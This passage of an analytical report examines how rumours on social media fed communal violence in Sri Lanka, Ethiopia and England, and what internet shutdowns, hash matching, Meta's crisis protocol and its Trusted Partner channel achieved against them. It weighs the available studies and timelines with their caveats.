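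People in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India also went on sharing false items in large numbers after well-known fact-checkers had debunked them, according to Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* The researchers proposed that WhatsApp flag such items, and designed a way to do so without weakening encryption. This is possible in principle because the sender's and recipient's phones hold the message in readable form, even though the company cannot read it in transit. Such a flag would have suited the Karachi kidnapping clip, which BOOM had debunked in 2017, but it would do nothing about a new rumour in its first hours.

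### Kandy, March 2018

Sri Lanka's population is mostly Sinhalese and Buddhist, with a Muslim minority. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) reports that rumours on social media helped set off attacks on Muslims in Ampara, in the east, in late February 2018. Days later a group of Muslim men beat a Sinhalese man in the Kandy district after a traffic dispute. He died of his injuries on 4 March, according to Global Voices (2018). The next day a mob of at least 200 people set fire to a mosque and at least 15 Muslim homes.

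| Date | Event | Time after the death |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | First arson | About a day |
| 6 March | State of emergency | About two days |
| 7 March | Block on social media, internet cut in Kandy | About three days |

The intervals here are measured from the death, and all would be longer if measured from the traffic dispute. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Sri Lanka's telecom authority blocks social media sites, messaging apps* (2018) and the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Sri Lanka blocks Facebook, social media, amid riots*, date the state of emergency to 6 March, but Global Voices puts it a day later.

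The regulator ordered every operator to block Facebook, Viber and WhatsApp across Sri Lanka for three days and to cut all internet access in Kandy, according to the International Federation of Journalists' *Sri Lanka blocks social media as communal violence escalates* (2018). Police had found anti-Muslim messages on social networks, including a video of a hard-line monk urging violence. This was reasonable evidence that social media was making things worse. But the order came two days after the first fires, when the rioters already knew one another and where the Muslim shops were.

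Oman Observer's *Sri Lanka blocks social media amid riots* (2018) reported that mobs in Kandy were still burning Muslim businesses on the day of the block, despite the state of emergency, the troops and the loss of the internet. By mid-March calm had returned, and Al Jazeera's *Did Sri Lanka's Facebook ban help quell anti-Muslim violence?* reported at least two dead, 232 homes destroyed and more than 280 arrests. As in Mandalay in 2014, the block coincided with a curfew and a large police operation, so it is impossible to isolate its effect.

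People could also get around the nationwide block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere so that the operator cannot tell the user is opening Facebook. Someone organising a riot has a stronger reason to install one than someone who checks Facebook for news of relatives. A VPN does not work where there is no connection at all, as in Kandy, but a complete cut also stops people in hiding from sending messages.

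The government moved faster the next time, responding within hours instead of three days. On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lankan churches and hotels, and the authorities blocked social media the same day. They said they wanted to stop false reports and the violence that might follow, but nobody could say what the block had achieved. ThePrint, an Indian news site, commented that many governments had justified shutdowns this way but none had later shown evidence that a shutdown protected the public.

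### Accidental outages in Germany

The effect of a shutdown is hard to measure because governments order shutdowns when they already expect trouble. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, avoided this problem by studying accidental outages. They collected 3,335 incidents aimed at refugees, from graffiti to arson, in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, and assigned each to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks.

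They measured hostility by the number of posts each week that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party opposed to immigration, and local exposure by the share of residents active on that page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places with more AfD page users. Comparing a hostile week with a quiet one, they associated a typical difference in exposure between two towns with 35% more attacks than average. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain the pattern.

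Müller and Schwarz then looked at what happened when people could not get online. From local faults that internet users had reported to the German news site Heise Online, they identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. There were also eight weeks with major Facebook failures across the country. Attacks on refugees were about 70% lower during the local outages and about 40% lower in the weeks when Facebook failed. The link between hostile posts and attacks disappeared in places without internet access. In the weeks when Facebook failed, the link shrank by about four-fifths in one version of the test and disappeared in another.

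The two headline percentages are less certain than the pattern behind them. The whole sample contains about one attack for every 150 municipality-weeks, so about two attacks would be expected in 313 of them, and a 70% fall from two is only one or two attacks. Because Müller and Schwarz divide attacks by the number of refugees, one more arson in a town with few refugees could have changed the estimate a lot. They compared the real outages with 500 sets of invented ones, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the sets. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the test doesn't show that the 70% estimate is reliable.

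The 40% figure comes from comparing eight weeks with all the others. Attacks rose and fell steeply during the refugee crisis, so eight weeks could easily be quiet by chance. The comparison between towns in the same week avoids that problem and is the best evidence in the study. Müller and Schwarz claim only that social media can spread feelings that already exist and push some people into acting on them, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

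### Ordered shutdowns in India

Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (a *bandh* is a general strike), reached a very different result for India. Rydzak, then at Stanford University, compared shutdowns statistically with records of collective action and found that shutdowns were associated with increases in violent action much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Indian state governments had ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns, and HuffPost India cites a count of 349 in the country between 2012 and 2019.

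Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs organisers who can tell people where to go and when to stop, while a riot needs much less coordination. Some people therefore turn from peaceful tactics to violent ones when the network goes down. He found only weak effects when he separated protests with organisers from leaderless ones. He also found that shutdowns accompanied by state violence encouraged peaceful action, which is hard to reconcile with a simple backfire effect. Rydzak and co-authors (2020) later described similar backfire effects in Africa, with Ethiopia among their cases.

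One objection is that officials cut the internet where they expect riots. If they predict well, shutdowns will accompany riots even if they prevent some of them. Political motives may also affect where shutdowns happen. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of shutdowns across India fits a strategy of targeting political opponents better than an impartial response to threats. If so, the state also treats the places under shutdown differently from the rest of the country, which makes it difficult to separate anger at the shutdown from other grievances.

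*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025), a third study, resembles the German one but uses Indian data. It analysed more than 22 million posts on Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists. It found that attacks on religious minorities rose the day after hashtags of "Jai Shri Ram", a Hindu devotional cry that nationalists have adopted, became more common. Attacks fell after hashtags naming Kabir, a poet associated with harmony between religions. Both links disappeared when more districts in a state lost internet access. The study excluded shutdowns that governments had ordered because of communal tension, so that official responses to riots would not distort the results.

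PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Schutte works, summarised this as showing that the absence of internet access "effectively halted this cycle". That overstates the finding. The statistical link between hashtags and attacks disappeared, but the attacks themselves could have continued for other reasons. The study locates attacks only by state and, by its own account, cannot prove cause. Its findings also pose a problem for proponents of faster content moderation, because most of the "Jai Shri Ram" posts were expressions of faith and broke no rule.

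The German and Indian findings can both be right, because they concern different kinds of violence at different stages. A few people can set fire to a refugee home after weeks of reading hostile posts, and if the posts stop for a week, some of them may never do it. Once a crowd has gathered, it already has a target, anger and leaders, so stopping the posts may do less to prevent violence. Consistent with this, Müller and Schwarz found a link between social media and arson, assault and property damage, but no reliable link with incidents at demonstrations.

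People who find that the government has cut them off may also conclude that something terrible is happening and that the state is hiding it, which an accidental outage would not suggest. Ordered shutdowns tend to come late. Kandy's came on the third day of arson. A shutdown might do some good inside the escalation window, but a government seldom knows then which of many rumours will end in violence, so using shutdowns early would mean often imposing them on towns where nothing was going to happen.

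### What shutdowns cost

A shutdown during a riot cuts off information for everyone in the area when they need it most. Families cannot find out which roads are safe, and victims cannot use the internet to call for help or send police their location. Police also lose access to village WhatsApp groups like those Rajeshwari's officers had joined in Telangana. Tech Policy Press reports that mobile suspensions around recent protests in Delhi cut off live updates and emergency communication.

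Estimates of the economic losses from shutdowns are large but rough. Finshots' *The economic costs of internet shutdowns* cites figures from Top10VPN, a VPN review site that has some stake in the subject. Top10VPN estimated that India lost $2.8 billion of a worldwide $4 billion in 2020, and nearly $320 million of $7.69 billion in 2024. Such totals tend not to show who bears the losses, which fall on people such as traders who take payment by phone and lose the day's income, and usually not on those who ordered the shutdown.

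Shutdowns do the gravest harm when the state itself is the attacker. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the campaign group Access Now and its partners, linked 70 shutdowns in 2025 to grave human rights abuses. It counts a shutdown as linked if murder, torture or a similar abuse took place in the same area and period. This does not show that officials cut the network to hide the abuse, but whatever their motive, witnesses could not report it at the time. In January 2026 Iran's government imposed a national blackout during mass protests, and by 12 February human rights monitors had confirmed 7,002 killings. In Tamu township in Myanmar, an aid worker said people had learned to run to underground shelters when their phones lost signal, because airstrikes tended to follow.

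Governments are ordering more shutdowns despite these costs. Rosson and Anthonio counted 289 in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 in 2025, when Myanmar had 95 and India 65. The Wire reports that shutdowns affected 28 countries in 2016 and 52 in 2025. Armed conflict triggered the most shutdowns, 125, and protests triggered 64, of which the authorities publicly acknowledged only a third. Some of the long-term rise probably reflects better detection, and the totals mix blocks on a single app with blackouts of whole regions. They are still more useful than UNESCO's figure of at least 300 shutdowns over two years, which Mishra (2026) reported for UN News. Access Now counted about that many in 2024 alone.

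Governments have also blocked services that people use to get around shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government must publish its suspension orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. The ruling still allowed short shutdowns, the kind officials most often use against riots.

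## Emergency procedures at the platforms, 2019 to 2023

Forwarding limits and shutdowns apply to all messages regardless of content. A platform that can see what its users post can also target a single video. Facebook had to do this on 15 March 2019, when a white supremacist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack on the first mosque live on Facebook.

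The company largely improvised that day. By 2022 the big platforms shared a procedure for such videos, and Meta had its own crisis protocol, a plan written in advance that sets who decides what, and how fast, in an emergency. The shared procedure could quickly handle copies of a known file, but in Ethiopia, where someone had to read and understand a threat in Amharic, people waited weeks for an answer.

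### The Christchurch video

The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Viewers of New Zealand shooting livestream didn't flag video, Facebook says*. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) gives most of the other times.

| Time after the stream began | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | The stream ends, after fewer than 200 live views and no user reports |
| 29 minutes | A user reports the video for the first time |
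| Not published | Police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes |
| 24 hours | Facebook has removed 1.5 million copies |

The video must still have been online when a user reported it, so Facebook took more than 29 minutes to respond. Business Insider noted that a reporter disputed the company's account, saying he had raised the alarm during the attack. If he was right, Facebook missed a chance to cut the stream.

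Cutting the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch attack would probably not have saved the people in the first mosque, because the attacker had planned the killings and did not need a crowd that a platform could have disrupted. Speed mattered because people could copy the video. The original drew only about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, but a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

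Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first day and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook live stream of terror attack seen by fewer than 200 people*. The other 300,000 appeared on the site first. The number of people who saw those would be a better measure of the harm than the number of copies, but Facebook did not give it. The footage also stayed dangerous for years. A gunman who killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 wrote that the video had inspired him.

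### One file, many copies

Platforms find copies by hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of files. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so anyone could evade it by trimming a video by a second. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. In August 2019, Facebook publicly released PDQ, its perceptual hash for still images, which turns each image into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The software counts the positions at which two strings differ and typically treats the images as the same if there are no more than 31. For a video, it compares a series of frames.

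To evade detection, people cropped the Christchurch video, added borders and filmed it playing on another screen. Facebook began matching the soundtrack to catch the screen recordings, and shared digital fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies.

It shared them through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. Members add hashes of terrorist material to a common database, and each company decides for itself what to do when an upload matches. In March 2019 the forum had no agreed way to start and run a joint response. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet. GIFCT then adopted its Content Incident Protocol.

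That protocol applies when an attacker or an accomplice has filmed or streamed an attack and the footage is spreading on a member's service. The forum declares an incident, alerts its members and keeps governments informed. Companies that have the video upload hashes of it and of each new variant, and the others check their own services for matches. The forum first declared an incident on 9 October 2019, when a gunman in Halle, Germany, failed to break into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. He had streamed the attack on Twitch, a live video site. Twitch said five people watched live and about 2,200 more saw the recording in the half hour before the company removed it.

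Twitch cut the stream of the Buffalo attack within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site, Streamable, drew more than three million views before that site removed it. A shared database can do little about copies on a service that does not check against it promptly.

Hash matching suits material like the Christchurch video because once a reviewer has judged the video, software can apply that decision to every copy without interpreting the content. Rumours are harder to match because their form is rarely fixed. The Indian kidnapping messages changed from city to city, and anyone could retype them or read them aloud in a voice message. Software can look for similar wording, but it may also flag police messages denying the rumour, which use much the same words.

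The old Syrian photographs that circulated with the Indian kidnapping rumours would have matched perfectly, but they were genuine pictures with false captions, and a news site might have had good reason to publish them. The trimmed clip from Karachi would have been a better candidate for matching, but GIFCT built its database for terrorism, not child-kidnapping hoaxes.

### Breaking the glass

For emergencies without a single known file, Facebook had what its staff called "break glass" measures, temporary changes to the site that they had prepared before the American election of 2020. On 6 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol had begun, the company required administrators of some groups to approve posts before they appeared. It automatically closed comments in groups where rates of hate speech or incitement were high, and used software to show people less content that probably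 broke its rules.

Requiring approval is a form of friction that works in any language. Demoting content and closing comments automatically need a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to recognise hate speech, and Facebook had none for Ethiopia in 2020. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) reports, from documents released by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook's automated removal system could not read the local script either. Facebook had already had nearly the same problem with Burmese fonts.

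The leaked documents also contain an account of why the company used such measures sparingly. A document from April 2020 discussed "soft actions", steps short of removal that Facebook could take in places at risk of violence. The employee who wrote it summarized Zuckerberg's view, saying that he did not want to apply soft actions broadly and that "We wouldn't launch if there were material trade-offs with MSI". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was a score that rose when people commented on a post or reacted to it, and Facebook had used it to rank posts since the end of 2017. The same document listed Ethiopia among the countries where the company would try soft actions temporarily.

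Hachalu Hundessa, a popular singer from Ethiopia's Oromo people, was murdered in June 2020. Calls for revenge spread on Facebook, and mobs carried out a wave of attacks. That month digital rights groups wrote to the company asking it to stop promoting posts that incited violence and to temporarily change its sharing functions. In November war broke out between the federal government and forces from Tigray, a northern region, and lasted two years. In 2021 Facebook's staff rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and their own capacity to deal with posts inciting violence there as zero out of three.

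### Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol

The push for a written plan came from the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review its content decisions. In its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Board told the company to "develop and publish a policy that governs Facebook's response to crises". Meta (2022) reported in August 2022 that it had codified one, and the Board took credit for the recommendation in its *2022 Annual Report*.

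According to Meta's short public description of its *Crisis Policy Protocol*, the company starts the protocol when it judges that a crisis has raised the risk of imminent harm, on its platforms or off them. Meta makes this decision internally, so a police force or local charity can warn the company but cannot start the protocol itself. Once the protocol is running, Meta can change its rules or products for the place concerned, and reverse the changes when the risk falls. Meta aims to respond quickly and consistently across countries while leaving room for local conditions.

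Such changes can lead platforms to remove too much. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered how certain its software had to be before taking down a post for hate speech or incitement. That December, the Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed videos from both sides of the war, including one showing injured people at a hospital in Gaza. A company may accept such mistakes for a few days in order to act quickly, but some of the people they harm are trying to document the violence.

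Two cases from Ethiopia show what a plan needed to fix. In July 2021 a user wrote in Amharic that Tigrayan forces had killed and raped people around the town of Raya Kobo and that Tigrayan civilians had helped them. Two moderators in turn judged that the post broke the rules. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the moderators had been wrong and restored the post. The Board ruled in December 2021 that it should have stayed down, because an unverifiable rumour accusing a whole community was dangerous in the middle of a war. It also asked for an independent study of how people had used Meta's platforms to spread hatred and rumours in Ethiopia. The next month Meta agreed to look into whether such a study was feasible. In October 2023 Amnesty found no sign that anyone had begun it.

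The other case began in February 2022, when the Tigray region's communications bureau urged federal soldiers to turn their guns on the prime minister's side. Users reported the post, but two reviewers who read Amharic left it up. Meta removed it two days later, after more than 300,000 views, because it happened to have a crisis response team working on Ethiopia, and the team's experts recognised the post as incitement. The Board objected that these teams operated for days or weeks, while the war had gone on for more than a year. It wanted Meta to consider a permanent mechanism for long conflicts.

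In another decision, the Oversight Board (2022) welcomed the protocol but asked Meta to implement it faster and explain in more detail how it would work. A protocol shortens the response only after someone decides to activate it, which Meta did about a week into the British riots of 2024. No law required companies to have such a protocol when Meta adopted its own, though the European Union and Britain have since moved towards such duties.

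### How long a priority report takes

In many countries Meta depends on outsiders to notice a threat. Its Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations, which regulators call trusted flaggers, a priority channel for reporting harmful posts. The best independent account of the programme's speed is *Safety at Stake* (2023) by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media. Internews is itself a partner and drew on its own experience as well as interviews, surveys and conversations with other partners. Of the 465 partners, 24 took part (about 5 per cent), with at least one from every major region.

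Almost all the partners Internews interviewed had at some point waited more than a month for an answer from Meta, and over a third had waited several months. Internews sent Meta a report about hate speech and incitement against LGBT people on 21 June 2022. Meta replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that it had found no violation. Every partner who had used the channel had used it to report something they thought would lead to imminent harm.

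After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Meta usually replied to its Ukrainian partners within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports. Internews concluded that Meta could respond as quickly anywhere if it paid for enough staff. That seems likely, but the comparison rests on very few organisations because Meta has at most a handful of partners in any one country.

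Some of the delay came from judgments about language. One partner described posts that showed a man, his car and its number plate with a caption such as "you know what you have to do", which local readers took as an instruction to kill him. Another reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State. Meta replied that the posts broke no rule, and removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent a link to the news. Partners who could message a Meta employee on Signal or WhatsApp often got an answer the same day, much as in Myanmar in 2017.

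Meta replied that such a small sample did not give "a full or accurate picture". It blamed the pandemic for slow responses between 2019 and 2021. It said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days, giving priority to any that involved a threat of imminent harm. The channel received about 1,000 reports a month, or roughly two per partner, and more than 50 people worked on the programme, though Meta did not say how much of their time it took. The sample probably does lean towards dissatisfied partners, since Internews could approach only organisations it already knew. But Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review, and it withheld its average response times.

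It released some figures later, after another recommendation from the Board. They appear in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*.

| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | 11,800 | 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within 5 days | 69% | 81% |

The median response time can be less than a day even when some reports wait several months, because half the reports may get a quick answer while a minority wait for weeks, and the median excludes reports that never get a final response. One of Internews's partners said that most of its reports since early 2022 had received an answer within five days, but about 20 per cent had taken weeks or had gone unanswered. That is close to the 19 per cent that Meta failed to resolve within five days in 2024. Meta breaks its figures down by regions as large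 as Africa, which hides any gap between one war and another.

Like other platforms' figures, Meta's median response time counts only from when the company receives a report. In May 2023 a user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell in Haiti, with voices calling for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta removed it eight days after that. Meta's measure would count eight days, although the video had been up for 19. The Board thought that by then Meta should have left the video up, because it was too late for removal to prevent harm and the video still had news value.

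The median of 0.87 days, or about 21 hours, would have been too slow for Mandalay but quick enough for Meareg Amare.

### Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia's Amhara region, belonged to the region's Tigrayan minority. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, posted his picture and claimed that he was hiding at the university after committing abuses. The next day it posted his photograph again, named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping to massacre people. Commenters called him a snake, and some asked why others were wasting time writing on Facebook instead of going to his house.

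| Date | Event | Time after the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2021 | First post | |
| 10 October | Post naming his neighbourhood | 1 day |
| 14 October | His son, Abrham Meareg, starts reporting the posts | 5 days |
| 3 November | Gunmen kill Meareg Amare | 25 days |
| 11 November | Meta first answers the reports | 33 days |

The men followed him home from the university and shot him outside his house. According to his family, they threatened to shoot anyone who tried to help, and he lay in the street for seven hours.

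Meta had 20 days between the first report and the murder. Abrham Meareg used the ordinary reporting function, not the partner channel, though the Ethiopian partners' experience suggests that the channel might have been no faster. At about this time Sama, the Nairobi contractor that reviewed posts for Meta, had around 25 moderators for Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people, and they covered three of its 85 languages. A former moderator told Amnesty that Meta could take months to answer when they flagged a new term used to incite violence against Tigrayans.

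His son believes that he would be alive if Meta had removed the posts. Removing them after a day or two would have kept his picture and neighbourhood from many people and ended a thread in which strangers were urging one another on. It is harder to say whether it would have stopped these men. They followed him from his workplace, so they did not need to know his neighbourhood, and no court has yet examined whether they had seen the posts. His widow recalled that after the couple returned from a stay in Addis Ababa, neighbours who had been friendly avoided them.

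Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal rights group, sued Meta in Nairobi on 14 December 2022. Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty, had been falsely accused on Facebook of being an agent of the Tigrayan side. Amnesty is a party with an interest in the case, which bears on how to read its report. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the claimants allege that Meta failed to take down dangerous posts, that its algorithm recommended them, and that it treated African users worse than others. They want a victims' fund of between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. According to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*, they also want Meta to apply the emergency steps that Facebook took after the Capitol attack.

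Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service required disputes to be heard in American courts. In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case, because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped that work three months after the filing. Amnesty International (2025) reported that the judge asked the Chief Justice to appoint a bench of several judges and that Meta sought permission to appeal.

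Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, wrote that the court would hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026, five years after the murder. The Kenyan claimants have nevertheless got further than the Rohingya refugees did in California, where their case ended under Section 230 without a ruling on how the algorithm worked.

### Since January 2025

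On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which he said would greatly reduce censorship. The company also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Its software would focus on the most serious violations, which Meta said included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less serious violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported a post.

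Relying on user reports is a poor way to catch a rumour that is gathering a crowd. Facebook said nobody reported the Christchurch stream while it was live, and a man in Bahir Dar who repeatedly reported posts about his father heard nothing for four weeks. Much depends on whether Meta's software still looks for incitement in a given language, which the examples Meta has given don't make clear.

The effect of Meta's January 2025 changes on its emergency channels is hard to establish. Meta still called the Trusted Partner programme a key part of its work when it updated its figures on 19 February 2025, but the figures stop in mid-2024. Meta does not pay its partners, and the American government's freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 hit many organisations of the kind that take part, including Internews. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and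 asked it to assess their effects outside the United States. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* presents users' accounts of more hate and harassment since January 2025, but UltraViolet and its partners were campaigning against the changes, and such accounts do not show how fast Meta responds to a threat of violence.

According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Meta closed the Sama operation in Nairobi, which handled moderation for Ethiopia, in early 2023. More than 200 jobs were lost, and Meta passed the work to another contractor, Majorel. Later that year, Meta told Amnesty that it could review posts in four Ethiopian languages and had hired more Ethiopians. The 2022 truce in Tigray has since collapsed, according to Gathimba, and Ethiopians still go to Facebook for news that their own media do not carry.

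## The Southport riots, 2024

Meta's crisis protocol was about two years old when riots spread across England in the summer of 2024. On 29 July Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, attacked a children's dance class with a knife in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool. He killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and wounded eight other children and two adults. Within hours people claimed online that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, and the next evening a crowd attacked the local mosque.

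The claim was false. Rudakubana was born in Cardiff to parents from Rwanda, and he was not a Muslim. Una Hakika's staff had to find out whether a rumour was true before they could answer it, but Merseyside Police had Rudakubana in custody from the start and only had to decide how much they could say about him.

### Nine days

Most of the times below come from two parliamentary inquiries, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) and the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In the second, Merseyside's chief constable, Serena Kennedy, described the first days.

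| Date and time | Event | Time since the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 11:47 | Emergency call | |
| 13:49 | First false claims about the attacker online | 2 hours |
| 16:49 | A post on X gives a false name | 5 hours |
| Evening | Kennedy says the suspect is originally from Cardiff | Same day |
| 30 July, about noon | Police say the name is wrong | 24 hours |
| 19:47 | First violence, at the Southport mosque | 32 hours |
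| 31 July, from 18:00 | Disorder in Manchester, Aldershot and London | 54 hours |
| About midnight | Police announce the charges | 60 hours |
| 1 August | A judge allows the press to name Rudakubana | About 3 days |
| 2–4 August | Riots in Sunderland, Hull, Liverpool, Rotherham and elsewhere | 4 to 6 days |
| 5 August | Meta starts its crisis protocol; Ofcom issues its first statement | 7 days |
| 7 August | Liverpool Crown Court jails three rioters; the disorder ends | 9 days |

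The escalation window, from the emergency call to the first violence, was 32 hours, or 27 hours if measured from the post with the false name. Police issued their correction nearly eight hours before the violence began, whereas the correction in Mandalay took 19 days.

The false name was "Ali Al-Shakati", and it spread with the claim that he had come to Britain by boat. Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American news channel, published the name in an article, then withdrew it and apologised. Journalists traced the site to a man in Pakistan. Police there arrested him, but a court released him for lack of evidence. British police arrested one X user under a new offence of sending a false message, but also dropped the case for lack of evidence. The offence requires proof that the sender knew the message was false, which is hard to establish when the sender may have believed it.

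Large accounts and the platforms' own software then spread the name much further. X listed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested it to users as something others had searched for. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher, estimated that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so the number of people who saw the claims was much smaller. Another widely quoted figure, a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, is close to meaningless because it adds up the followers of every account that used the name.

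By 30 July, Jones had counted at least 27 million impressions for posts that said or guessed the attacker was a Muslim, a migrant, a refugee or a foreigner. If the two counts are comparable, more than four-fifths of the impressions came after that day. Each post may have reached most of its audience within hours, as Goldstein and colleagues found for Facebook in 2021, but people kept writing new posts with the same claim. A platform that acted on the third day would therefore have acted after the Southport riot but before most of the impressions.

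The disorder grew after the attacker's real name became public. The judge lifted the ban on naming Rudakubana on 1 August, partly because silence was letting others spread misinformation, and the worst violence came the following weekend. In Rotherham a crowd tried to burn a hotel that housed asylum seekers. Protests took place in 28 towns and cities, and many became riots. The false name can therefore explain much of the first riot but much less of the later ones. Some rioters may never have seen the correction or may not have believed it, but people who were angry about immigration in general did not need the attacker to be an immigrant. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned MPs against blaming only the medium that carried the messages.

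### Why the police said so little

After an arrest, the standard practice of police in England is to give the suspect's age, the area the person comes from and the place of arrest, and normally to release a name only on charge. Kennedy did this on the evening of the attack. She first said that the suspect was originally from Cardiff, because her force knew only that he had moved from there, and within several hours she could say that he was born there. Anyone who heard this had reason to doubt the story that he had arrived by boat. But the police did not say that the name was wrong until noon the next day, though the law allowed them to say so earlier.

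Two laws restricted what the police could add. The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 protects the identity of defendants under 18, so the police could not counter the false name with the real one. The Contempt of Court Act 1981 applies from arrest and covers any publication that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to a case, whatever the publisher intended. Its main purpose is to keep jurors from learning things about a defendant that the court would not let them hear, which in this case included an earlier conviction and referrals to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism. Rudakubana pleaded guilty in January 2025, so no jury tried him, but nobody could have counted on that in July 2024.

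Police and prosecutors spent the evening of 31 July arguing about whether to disclose the suspect's religion. Kennedy wanted to include it when she announced the charges. Muslims around the country were under attack, and reported hate crimes in Merseyside rose that week from the usual figure of about 130 to about 170. She gave MPs her account of the disagreement.

| 31 July | Step |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | Police email the national Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to propose a joint press conference |
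| About 21:30 | Police send the CPS a draft that gives the religion of the suspect and his parents |
| Late evening | Local prosecutors object during a 90-minute meeting at police headquarters |
| 23:30 | The national CPS press office emails that the police may include the religion |
| About midnight | Kennedy, who has not seen the email, announces the charges without it |

The local prosecutors asked why the force was departing from its usual wording, and feared that the change would endanger the trial. Kennedy said she took her direction from the senior prosecutor in the room because her priority was justice for the three families. She was defending her decision, so her account may lean in her favour, but it also reflects badly on her force, where somebody had missed the national office's reply. A suspect's religion is seldom evidence that he committed a crime, and the national office evidently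 thought the risk to the trial was acceptable. It reached that view about seven hours after the first email.

This argument took place a day after the attack on the mosque, although it is often described as the cause of the riots. Before the attack, the police had already said that the suspect came from Cardiff and that the name was false. Kennedy could not remember when she had learned his religion, so it is unclear whether she could have announced it in time. Asked whether more information on 29 July would have prevented the disorder, she said it was difficult to say.

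### What MPs and inspectors found

The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that the limits on disclosure had done harm and that the lack of information "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The Independent (2025) reported that the MPs considered the laws out of date in the age of social media. Kennedy made a similar point about the agreement between police, prosecutors and the media on what to release, which was 19 years old and predated Telegram. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, was already reviewing contempt of court.

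Some of what the authorities withheld was also embarrassing. A public inquiry under Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, found in April 2026 that the attack "could and should" have been prevented (Arrowsmith, 2026, *Southport Inquiry*). People who suspected that the state was hiding something were wrong about the boat and the name, but the public did not learn about missed warnings for months. Outsiders could not tell restrictions that protect a trial from a cover-up, and officials could not explain the difference without disclosing what they were withholding.

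His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire and Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published two reports. The first, from December 2024, found that police had failed to denounce false claims in real time, according to Eastern Eye's *Watchdog slams police for handling of anti immigration riots*. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, said that police intelligence had missed warning signals over the previous 24 months. This is a more serious criticism than the failure to denounce false claims in real time, because the police had two years to notice the signals.

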